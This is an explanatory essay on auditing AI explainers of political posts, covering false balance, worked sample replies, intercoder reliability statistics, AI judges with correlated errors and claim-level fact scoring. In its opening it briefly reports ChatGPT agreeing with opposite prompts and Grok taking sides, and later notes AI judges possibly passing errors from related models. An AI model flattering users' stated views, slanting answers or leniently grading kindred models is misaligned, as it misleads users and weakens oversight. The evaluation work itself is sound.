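Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test with two prompts, one saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with each prompt, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both prompts without taking a side. Treating all users alike is necessary but doesn't guarantee a fair answer, since Grok was consistent and still took a side.

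An explainer can still adapt its language and level of detail to the user. It should also give different answers to different questions, even if the people asking them have different politics.

### Three replies to the 20 mph post

*Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) lists five rules that the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed for communicating evidence: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate people against misinformation. A 120-word reply can omit background and secondary arguments, but it must include the answer to the question, the fact that most changes the reader's understanding, the strength of the evidence and the limits of what it shows.

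The replies below all answer a user who has asked whether the invented post is true. This one is falsely balanced:

> The effect of the 20 mph zone is disputed. Critics say injuries rose and that the council hid a report. The council claims it expected injuries to fall. Some studies support such zones and others don't. Both sides make valid points.

The first line describes the argument but not the evidence, so the user still doesn't know what happened to injuries. The second repeats a true statement about the city and an unsupported accusation as if they were equally credible. In the third, "claims" casts doubt on the council, although anyone could read its published forecast. The line about studies leaves out that two found fewer injuries, one found no change and none found an increase. The last line praises both sides without naming any valid points.

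The next reply has better facts but slips in a verdict on values:

> The post is mostly false. Injuries rose from 500 to 510 across the city but fell from 60 to 48 in the zone. The council published its forecast, so it hid nothing. Some drivers resent the limit, but safer streets are worth slightly longer journeys, and the zone deserves more time.

"Mostly false" covers the whole post, including the demand to scrap the zone, which can't be false because it isn't a factual claim. The injury figures are right, but "safer streets" is too confident without a comparison with similar streets or a warning that the data covers only one year. Publishing one forecast doesn't prove that the council hid nothing else. "Resent" makes the drivers' objection sound like a mood, and "slightly longer" is a guess, because the record contains no journey times. "A small price" and "deserves more time" express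 the explainer's own values.

The reply mentions the other side, but that isn't enough to make it neutral. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* found the same pattern in GPT-5.5's answers to political questions. Only 21.1% of the answers failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance, but 72.6% showed some preference for the left.

This reply meets the standards in 115 words:

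> This is only partly true. Injuries rose across the city, from 500 to 510, but fell from 60 to 48 in the zone and from 60 to 57 on similar streets outside it. One year of figures is weak evidence, but it suggests the zone helped, and two of three studies of similar zones found fewer injuries. I found no evidence that the council hid a report or knew the zone would fail. It published a forecast that injuries would fall. Figures alone can't settle whether to scrap the zone. Supporters say fewer injuries justify slower driving, while opponents say a small, uncertain benefit doesn't justify slowing everyone down.

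The opening answers the question and acknowledges what the resident got right. The figures for the zone come next, then those for the similar streets, which help readers judge whether the zone caused the fall. The next two sentences say which way the evidence leans, how weak it is and what would improve it. They also address the factual part of "punished for nothing".

The second paragraph describes the accusations as unsupported and includes the one relevant fact about the council. The third shows where the evidence ends, uses "say" for both sides and gives each a case consistent with the record. Opponents get four more words than supporters, but that difference doesn't matter. The reply would also need links to the injury figures and the forecast. At about 650 characters, it would have fit within the 750-character limit in xAI's 2025 instructions.

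### Does stating a finding make the explainer a judge of truth?

A falsely balanced reply is also a judgement, because it implies that the evidence is divided. It therefore doesn't satisfy people who object that a company's software has no business deciding what is true. It is also harder to challenge, since it contains no figure to check. A resident who reads "from 60 to 48" can look up the count and, if the figures are wrong, show that they are.

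The objection is stronger as a warning about errors. Forum AI reports that about 30% of 12,542 chatbot answers contained at least one factual error, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. These figures call for some caution because Goldfarb and colleagues had validated their automated judges for neutrality and source quality, but not yet for accuracy. Even so, an explainer that is often wrong should show its sources, match its confidence to the evidence and say so when it finds nothing.

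Someone also has to check the AI's explanations. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that independent experts should do this, rather than AI companies or governments. Forum AI sells that service, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it is right that companies have a conflict of interest when they grade their own products.

A fair explanation should also state a finding to inform the reader's decision. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group where Spiegelhalter worked, wanted people to make up their own minds, "informed by the evidence, not persuaded by the communicator". The 115-word reply likewise leaves the decision about the zone to the reader.

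### Can withholding a verdict favour one side?

It can, because the zone already exists and will stay if nobody is persuaded either way. Fisher and colleagues argued more generally that silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

However, the 115-word reply does include the case for scrapping the zone, which supporters of the status quo may not have considered. A verdict would favour one side more directly, and an AI explainer would repeat it to everyone who asked. The worry is still a reason for the explainer to report consequences even when they help one side. If the zone had halved deaths, leaving that out to seem neutral would be a serious mistake.

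Some moral questions also shouldn't get this treatment. Hall thinks that certain principles may need to matter more than how slanted an answer seems, and OpenAI already instructs its models to say that slavery is wrong. Developers have to make a value judgement about which questions belong in this group, but they can keep the list short and publish it so that people can see and dispute what they treat as settled.

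For everything else, if a user presses for an answer, an explainer can still help by tying each conclusion to a priority. If the user cares most about preventing injuries, the limited evidence favours keeping the zone. If journey times matter more, the explainer should say that nobody has measured them.

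## How reliably can coders judge balance?

To check whether an AI explainer meets these standards, someone has to judge many of its explanations, and other people who apply the same rules should reach the same judgements. Media researchers do this with content analysis. Coders sort texts into categories by following a set of written rules, called a codebook, and the researchers count the results. Intercoder reliability is how closely independent coders agree when they use the same codebook, corrected for chance.

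### From codebook to result

To measure how often an AI explainer's replies are balanced, a team first chooses the unit, which is the piece of text that gets one label, such as a whole explanation, a sentence or a claim. It then writes a codebook with specific rules, because coders told only to "decide whether the explanation is balanced" would each use their own idea of balance. One rule might tell coders to mark an explanation as unbalanced if it calls a claim disputed when the evidence supplied clearly favours one side. The rule could come with examples that narrowly pass and narrowly fail.

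Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, recommend training the coders on a few texts and revising the codebook until they mostly agree. The coders then work alone on a pilot test of about 30 texts. If that goes well, they start on the full sample, and at least two of them code the same randomly chosen part of it, usually between 50 and 300 texts. The researchers use this overlap to calculate agreement separately for each question in the codebook.

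Finally, the coders can settle their remaining disagreements by discussing them, taking a majority vote or asking an expert to decide. The researchers need to measure agreement first, because coders who have discussed a case are no longer independent.

Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the alpha measure, explains in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that coders should work independently because researchers want to know whether other people could produce the same data from the written instructions alone. Coders who are friends, have a stake in the result or discuss the rules as they go may agree for reasons that aren't in the codebook.

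Lombard and colleagues also advise researchers not to code their own studies if they can avoid it. This is hard in practice, and two of the three researchers coded the articles for their own survey of 200 content analyses. That survey found that only 69% of the analyses reported any reliability figure.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two coders give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Two people guessing between two equally likely categories would agree about half the time. Chance agreement is even higher when one category is very common. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a category that covers 95% of texts. Two coders who each pick that category at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of the texts.

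Scott's pi, from 1955, corrects for this:

> pi = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is how much the coders' agreement exceeded the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded it. Squaring each category's share of all the labels the two coders gave, then adding up the squares, gives the expected agreement.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, has the same formula but calculates expected agreement from each coder's own label frequencies. If one coder says "balanced" 90% of the time and the other 70%, expected agreement is 0.68 for pi but 0.66 for kappa, so kappa is slightly higher. Artstein and Poesio prefer pi or alpha for testing a codebook, because a consistent difference between coders is a sign that other people won't be able to reproduce the results.

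Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For two coders and two categories, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a simpler version:

> alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (a × b)

Here n is the total number of labels, d is the number of texts on which the coders disagree, and a and b are the numbers of labels in the two categories. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends alpha as the standard measure because it also works with more than two coders, ordered scales and missing labels.

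### Why 92% agreement can be good or bad

Suppose two coders judge 100 explanations and agree on 92 of them. The table shows the result for a batch in which nearly all the explanations are balanced and for one in which about half are. In both batches, each coder calls four of the eight disputed explanations balanced.

| | Mostly balanced batch | Evenly mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "balanced" | 90 | 46 |
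| Both say "unbalanced" | 2 | 46 |
| Coders disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 0.887 | 0.500 |
| Scott's pi | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the mostly balanced batch, 188 of the 200 labels are "balanced" and 12 are "unbalanced". The agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so the coders could beat chance by at most 0.113. They beat it by 0.033, which is 0.29 of that maximum (0.033 ÷ 0.113). Alpha is also 0.29 (1 − 199 × 8 ÷ (188 × 12)).

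In the evenly mixed batch, each category has 100 labels, so the expected agreement is only 0.5. Pi is therefore 0.42 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84, and alpha is 1 − 199 × 8 ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.84.

The difference is clearer in the "unbalanced" labels alone. In the mostly balanced batch, each coder calls six explanations unbalanced, but they agree on only two. In the evenly mixed batch, each calls 50 unbalanced and they agree on 46. If a team reported from the mostly balanced batch that "6% of explanations were unbalanced", both coders' labels would support the percentage, but the coders would mostly disagree about which explanations were unbalanced.

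### Why the unit changes the result

The same readings can also produce different agreement scores depending on whether the coders' judgments are compared by sentence or by explanation. For example, two coders might read ten explanations of six sentences each. They agree that three explanations contain one slanted sentence each and that three contain none. In each of the other four, one coder marks a single sentence as slanted and the other marks none, with each coder marking a sentence in two of the four.

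The same judgments of individual sentences can give different levels of agreement, depending on the unit. When the unit is the sentence, the coders agree on 56 of 60 (93%) and pi is 0.56. When the unit is the whole explanation, and one slanted sentence makes an explanation unbalanced, they agree on only six of ten and pi is 0.20.

A larger unit is not always worse. Coders who disagree about several sentences may still agree that the explanation as a whole is slanted. A whole explanation also has an order and an emphasis that coders can't see in separate sentences. With smaller units, coders may also divide the text differently. Artstein and Poesio describe this problem in studies that split texts by topic, where people tend to agree on the main parts but not on exactly where each begins.

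### How high is high enough?

Krippendorff usually recommends an alpha of at least 0.8, and only tentative conclusions from figures between 0.667 and 0.8. Lombard and colleagues consider 0.9 nearly always acceptable, 0.8 acceptable in most situations, and 0.7 sometimes enough for exploratory work. They allow lower figures for measures that correct for chance. In medicine, many researchers follow a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. An alpha of 0.65 would therefore be substantial on that scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

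These thresholds are conventions. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls them arbitrary and without theoretical foundation, and suggests the right threshold may depend on how difficult and subjective the task is. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 boundary very cautiously in 1980 and later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard".

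The choice of rule can decide whether a study passes. In their own survey, Lombard and colleagues accepted a question if either alpha reached 0.7 or percent agreement reached 90%. The mostly balanced batch would pass that test despite an alpha of 0.29. In *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), Krippendorff replied to their article, arguing that misconceptions about how these measures behave were common in the field.

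### The dispute over rare categories

Some researchers think that a score of 0.29 is too low for coders who agree on 92 of 100 texts. They prefer measures that depend less on how common each category is, such as Gwet's AC1. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for a question that people answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. In the worked example, AC1 would be 0.91 for the mostly balanced batch and 0.84 for the evenly mixed one, which is the reverse of their order under kappa.

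Artstein and Poesio accept that coders can label most texts correctly and still get a low agreement score, but they defend the score. When one category is very common, coders can agree by giving almost every text that label without reading closely, so only their labels for the rare category show whether they can tell the two apart.

This defence is convincing for an audit of AI explanations, because the auditor is looking for the unbalanced ones. AC1 would be more reasonable if the auditor only wanted to know how often two coders would give a typical explanation the same label.

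A low score from a small sample is also imprecise. If the coders had agreed that one more of the disputed explanations was unbalanced, alpha would have risen from 0.29 to 0.43. Krippendorff advises using a sample large enough for coders to agree on each category at least five times by chance. With 6% of labels in the rare category, that would take about 1,400 explanations. A sample that deliberately includes more unbalanced explanations could be smaller, but its percentages would not describe the explainer's normal output.

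Researchers can also report the uncertainty directly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose counting all the ambiguous texts first one way and then the other. If the eight disputed explanations are the ambiguous ones, between 2% and 10% of the mostly balanced batch is unbalanced, which is more informative than a single figure of 6%.

### The two climate studies

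The studies behind the best-known figures on false balance in climate news tested reliability in very different ways. Boykoff and Boykoff each coded a pre-test sample of articles independently and reported a reliability rate of 93%. They wrote that their testing accounted for chance but named no coefficient, so the 93% is probably percent agreement.

If the pre-test had the same mix of categories as their final sample, 93% agreement about the causes of warming would give a pi of about 0.88, which is good. But they published one average for two questions, and agreement on one of them may have been weaker. For example, if they had agreed on 98% of articles about causes and 88% of articles about policy, the average would still be 93%, but pi for the policy question would be only about 0.67.

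The two coders had also designed the categories and had a hypothesis about what they would find, so their agreement doesn't show that a stranger could apply the same rules. A pre-test also can't show whether coders become careless or change their standards over the hundreds of articles that follow.

McAllister and colleagues were more thorough, with two of their six coders reading each of the 4,856 articles. The pairs changed once during coding. The team reported 89.6% agreement, an alpha of 0.81 and a pi of 0.809.

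However, those coefficients fit the published counts only if they include the 2,194 articles that took no position on the causes of climate change. About 45% of the full sample is "not applicable" and 49% matches the scientific consensus, so expected agreement is 0.45 and pi is 0.81. Among the 2,662 relevant articles, 90% are in one category, and expected agreement rises to 0.82. If the coders agreed on 89.6% of these articles too, pi would be only about 0.44. The real figure could be higher or lower, since the paper reports agreement only for the whole sample. The coders may have been much better at recognising articles that discussed causes than at telling false balance from accurate coverage.

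The main finding holds despite this problem. The coders disagreed on how to label about 505 articles. Even if all of them were falsely balanced, that category would make up about a quarter of the relevant articles, still less than half the share in the 2004 study. Comparisons between newspapers are less reliable, because some newspapers had only 50 or 60 relevant articles.

The team met regularly to discuss differences and update the codebook. This probably improved the labels, but it makes the agreement figure harder to interpret. Coders may have agreed on later articles because of what they said in the meetings, and another team with only the final codebook might agree less. Articles coded early may also have fallen under slightly different rules from those coded late.

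Tone was particularly hard to judge because some articles mocked the idea of human-caused climate change without denying it. The coders generally went by the content unless the tone was strong, and the team decided it didn't need a perfect rule because readers also differ in whether they notice sarcasm. An audit of AI explanations would face the same difficulty with words such as "claims" and "resent".

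### Agreeing on the wrong thing

High reliability shows that coders apply a rule consistently, but the rule is valid only if it measures what the researchers care about. Even if Boykoff and Boykoff had agreed perfectly about which articles gave equal attention to opposing climate policies, calling those articles biased would still have been a mistake.

It is easy to write a coding rule that is reliable but useless. If a codebook counted an explanation as balanced when it gave each side the same number of sentences, coders would agree almost every time. But the falsely balanced reply about the 20 mph zone could pass, and a reply that spent most of its words on evidence against the post could fail. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a tension between reliability and usefulness, since mechanical rules are easy to repeat but tend to miss the concept, while rules that rely on judgement leave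 more room to disagree.

In their own data, agreement varied widely by concept. The three researchers, all PhD students, sorted 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, using codebooks based on those studies. They had no training and did not discuss the task. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and 0.75 for whether a text was about taxes, but 0.46 for moral rhetoric and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. Agreement could also be low on subject matter, as with the enforcement of smoking bans (0.22). Still, judging balance is likely to be among the harder tasks because it involves tone and emphasis.

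A better codebook can make coders agree much more. For one task, the researchers wrote clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, which is still below Krippendorff's lower limit. Part of the gain may have come from having the same three people code the same texts again.

### Coders who share politics

Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two coders who support the 20 mph zone may both read the reply's statement that "safer streets are worth slightly longer journeys" as common sense, so neither marks it as an opinion. Their alpha would be high, and the codebook would look sound. Two opponents of the zone might agree just as well that the sentence is propaganda.

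Krippendorff recommends using enough coders to reflect the variety of people who will have to rely on the results, and warns that two may be too few. For contested posts, that means recruiting coders from both sides of the dispute. They will probably agree less often, partly because of the hostile media effect, but when they do agree, their agreement is better evidence. Artstein and Poesio compare it to advice on shares. You have better reason to buy if a habitual optimist and a habitual pessimist both recommend it than if two optimists do.

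A team with mixed coders should report agreement within each side as well as between the sides. If supporters agree with supporters and opponents with opponents, but the two groups disagree, the codebook is clear enough for people who share a view but doesn't produce agreement across views. A single alpha for the whole team would hide this. Averaging the labels wouldn't solve the problem either. Averaging reduces random differences between people. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the alpha for one person's grades was only 0.571, while the average grade of a panel had a reliability of 0.802 on a related measure. But averaging doesn't remove any error that all the coders share.

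### Language models as coders

A language model can apply a codebook to thousands of explanations in a day, and recent models do it about as consistently as people. Nakamura and colleagues also gave their 14 tasks to 13 models. In the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the seven harder tasks, the researchers' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A group of 165 paid online workers coded a selection of the texts and agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

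The models also tended to struggle with the texts that people disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a model is wrong when it disagrees with a person. That is fair, but a model isn't good enough for an audit just because it matches people who agree with each other at 0.28.

Using several models as judges protects against mistakes only if they don't all make the same ones. If three judges each misjudge 10% of texts independently, all three will be wrong on only one text in 1,000. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on one text in ten, and they will agree every time.

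Language models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than by chance, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on three sets of questions about what follows from a short text. All 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38 questions in one set, eight in another and four in the third. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. Some of those questions may have been hard, or the human answer may have been wrong.

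Choosing models from different companies doesn't seem to help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of AI judge, but couldn't establish whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or something else.

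This weakens the evidence from company tests in which one AI judge confirms another, as GPT-5 did for Claude's verdicts on political even-handedness. Most of the answers also passed, so the two judges could have agreed on many of them by chance.

AI judges may also overrate answers from other strong models. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.8). But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. An audit that used AI judges to check an AI explainer could miss faults in the same way.

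Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample, then concentrate on texts where the models disagree. Those texts are a good place to find unclear rules. In *CulturalRiddles*, the human graders disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided the AI judges, over eight times the rate for the other answers. But the models can all make the same error, so an auditor also has to keep hand-checking a random sample of the texts where they agree.

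## Does coding an explanation claim by claim make a good audit?

In claim-level coding, an auditor splits an explanation into single claims and judges each one. Coders who can't agree on whether the whole explanation is balanced may still agree about its claims. The method is good for finding false statements, but on its own it is a poor way to judge balance, because an explanation can mislead people without containing a false claim.

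### How claim-level coding works

Researchers developed the method to find factual errors in long AI answers. Because a sentence can be partly right, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) divided AI-written biographies into short statements, each containing one piece of information. Annotators checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score was the share of statements it supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT.

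Two later methods also handle text other than biographies. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague references such as "he" and drops irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, objected that SAFE still extracted opinions and trivia. From a description of a museum called Longwood House, SAFE produced four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked, and human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

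An answer that says very little can easily get a perfect score if the score is just the share of its claims that are true. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also reward the number of supported claims, up to a target called K. VeriScore sets K at the median number of claims per answer.

> precision = supported claims ÷ all claims
>
> recall = supported claims ÷ K (at most 1)
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

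Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, apply claim-level coding to political news in a test for Forum AI. An AI model first lists every claim in an answer that might be checkable, and a filter then keeps only those that meet four conditions. These invented claims about the 20 mph zone would each fail one of them:

| Condition | A claim that fails it |
|---|---|
| Standalone | "It fell there." |
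| Specific | "Injuries changed." |
| Single | "Injuries rose across the city and fell in the zone." |
| Faithful to the text | "The zone reduced injuries", if the reply said only that the figures suggest this. |

A person or an AI model then looks for evidence on each remaining claim, and the researchers combine the verdicts into a score.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because their score depends on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. An explanation of a contested post can violate all three. Min and colleagues warned that the score doesn't suit debatable facts or writing that deceives by implication.

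### Mistakes in splitting the text

There is no natural limit to how finely a text can be split into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags, which contains a claim about each state but also the claim that California exists. Counting such trivial truths can lower the error rate. One false claim among five is an error rate of 20%, but if an auditor splits the true claims further and gets ten claims in total, the rate falls to 10%.

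Splitting an explanation into claims can also lose content. Metropolitansky and Larson tested several methods of extracting claims on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. About 99% of the claims that VeriScore extracted followed from the text, but they covered only 56% of the checkable information. Claimify, the researchers' own method, was equally faithful and covered 88%. An auditor who checked only whether the extracted claims were faithful would not notice that VeriScore had left out nearly half of the checkable information.

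A claim may also lose the context that makes it true when it is extracted. Suppose a text says that John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false. In the 20 mph dispute, "Injuries rose" has the same problem if it doesn't say where.

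Estimates of how often extraction goes wrong vary with the kind of text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that only one of 410 extracted claims misstated the original answer, and 13 others needed more context. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary advice, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, mostly minor ones that barely changed the scores. Claims are harder to extract from social media posts. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), an AI model found 190 of the 338 claims (56%) that people had listed from tweets about a US election, even counting partial matches. This last result matters most for auditing an AI explainer, because the auditor has to split the post into claims as well as the reply.

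Even the same software can split the same text into different claims from one run to the next. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored a set of answers twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

### Mistakes in checking the claims

Automatic checkers tend to be more reliable when they accept a claim than when they reject one. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a review of 606 claims that another checker had rejected. Only 284 were real errors in the medical answers, and 235 were mistakes by the checker. The remaining 87 were correct according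 to another source or followed a different version of the guidelines.

Part of the reason is that most claims are true. Suppose 40 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches all 40 but also wrongly rejects 3% of the true ones, or about 29. Roughly four in ten rejections are then wrong, even though the checker is right about 97% of the claims. An auditor should therefore have people review the rejected claims before publishing an error rate.

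The results also depend on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, the share of supported claims in long biographies fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. If VeriScore finds no evidence for a true claim, it gives that claim the same label as a false one. A reply about a council's speed limit would therefore score poorly unless the auditor supplied the council's records.

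Claims also differ in importance. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. These answers are close to what an AI explainer produces. Only 25% of their 1,913 claims directly answered the question, while 65% gave related information and the rest were irrelevant. All six AI models tested as checkers were worse at checking the direct answers than the related information. A good average score can therefore hide poor performance on the claims that users care about most.

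Careful human checking is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, so 100 replies with six claims each would cost $4,500. Automatic checking is cheaper but can be slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore needs about 60 calls to AI models and search engines, and 100 seconds, to check a typical 14-sentence answer.

### How NewsBench tested its own judgements

NewsBench is the most relevant test for AI explainers because it evaluates both single claims and whole answers. Forum AI collected 3,135 prompts on political subjects. People had written 1,500 of them on Reddit, other social media and forums, experts wrote 750 to expose weaknesses, and the other 885 were synthetic prompts to fill gaps. Forum AI gave them all to the versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 available on 10 May 2026. Each model could search the web and had the same instruction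 to be accurate, concise and open about uncertainty.

Senior practitioners from journalism, policy and intelligence set the standards for judging the roughly 12,500 answers. Other specialists applied the standards to samples, and the senior practitioners settled their disagreements. The team then adjusted AI judges to match the experts' labels and tested them on new material. The table gives the results of that test, with agreement reported as Krippendorff's alpha. The F1 scores combine precision and recall to show how well each AI judge matched the experts' final labels, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

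| Question | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge's match with experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Is the source state-controlled media? | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Is this claim true? | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Is the whole answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Which way does a non-neutral answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Surprisingly, experts agreed less about whether a claim was true than about whether an answer was neutral. Their agreement on claims was also well below Forum AI's own minimum of 0.67.

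Wilde and colleagues asked the experts to explain their labels and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they were enough to support "most states".

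However, the figures of 0.39 and 0.72 are not directly comparable. The first comes from about 300 claims and the second from about 160 whole answers. Fact-checking specialists judged the claims and looked for evidence themselves, so they may have relied on different sources. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators read the same search results and reached 0.73 on a similar measure, though on only 50 claims.

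Alpha also depends on the mix of labels. Wilde and colleagues selected the claims so that 20% were false. In the neutrality test, about 100 of the 160 answers seem to have failed, judging by how many Goldfarb and colleagues then rated for political lean. If the experts used the labels in these proportions, they agreed on about 80% of the claims and 87% of the answers. If the claim labels had been as evenly mixed as those in the neutrality test, 80% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.58. Truth was still harder to agree on than neutrality, but the gap is smaller than the difference between the two alphas makes it look.

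### What happens to ambiguous claims

Forum AI's experts marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. They marked all other claims true, including ambiguous ones and those on which people legitimately disagreed. VeriScore, by contrast, counts a claim as unsupported unless the evidence supports it.

An audit's result can depend heavily on how it counts unresolved claims. When Song and colleagues' annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found that the evidence supported 55%, contradicted about 3% and left 42% unresolved. VeriScore's rule would count 45% of these claims against the models, while Forum AI's would count only the roughly 3% that the evidence contradicted. Forum AI's experts could search beyond the first page of results, so they would probably have resolved more of the claims, but more searching can't settle a question on which the evidence is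 weak.

Counting ambiguous claims as true avoids unfairly marking a model wrong, but it also misses overconfidence. If an explainer told the resident "the zone works", the claim would be counted as true because one year of figures doesn't clearly contradict it. An audit of balance therefore needs a third label for unsettled claims, and coders should check whether the reply's wording is more certain than the evidence allows.

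### Low error rates and frequent errors

Even when coders agree on every claim, the result depends on how the auditor adds up the verdicts.

| Model | Average share of claims that were false | Answers with at least one false claim | Claims per answer | Answers that passed for neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 17.0 | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 24.6% | 11.5 | 83.0% |
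| GPT-5.5 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 13.9 | 74.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 19.0 | 70.1% |

More than 95% of Claude's claims were true, but two in five of its answers contained a false claim because a typical answer made 17 claims. If each claim had an independent 4.3% chance of being false, about 53% of the answers would contain an error. The actual share is lower, probably because errors cluster in certain answers.

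Claude had the highest share of false claims, but Grok had the most answers with at least one error, partly because its answers made more claims.

For someone who reads a single reply on X, the share of replies with an error is more useful than the share of false claims. But that measure penalises longer answers and counts a wrong date in the background the same as a wrong verdict on the post. A model can lower the share of false claims by adding true but irrelevant statements, and Amatya and colleagues found such padding in about two fifths of long answers. An auditor could report both figures, along with how often replies answered the user's question correctly.

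Accuracy is also a poor measure of neutrality. GPT-5.5 made by far the fewest false claims but passed on neutrality less often than Claude or Gemini. Good sources don't guarantee accuracy either. Claude scored highest for source quality but made more false claims than GPT-5.5.

The AI judges add some uncertainty to all these figures. The judge that checked claims tended to be stricter than the experts. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found the judge's verdict correct or defensible in 60% of them. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

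The judges were also the same as, or closely related to, some of the models they judged. GPT-5.5 helped to check the claims and came first for accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 judged neutrality and its successor came a close second. GPT-5.5 might have accepted some false claims because it would have made the same ones.

### How true claims can mislead

The most serious weakness of claim-level coding is that it examines only what a text contains. Min and colleagues give the example of an AI-written biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession and that she was queen, but not how she regained her place. Every statement in it could be correct and the reader would still be missing a crucial fact.

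AI judges are particularly bad at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and either removed a fact or added or altered one. They tested how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the judge succeeded in 79% to 94% of cases when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but in only 50% to 63% when they had removed one. In news, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that AI models often failed to notice misleading omissions in headlines and images, even when they had the full article to compare.

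The order of true statements can mislead too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes. In one illustration, a man's violence leads a woman to leave him and go out with someone else. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. FActScore scored 50.45 at telling the accurate summaries from the rearranged ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The AI model behind FActScore still scored only 64.23 when it judged each summary as a whole.

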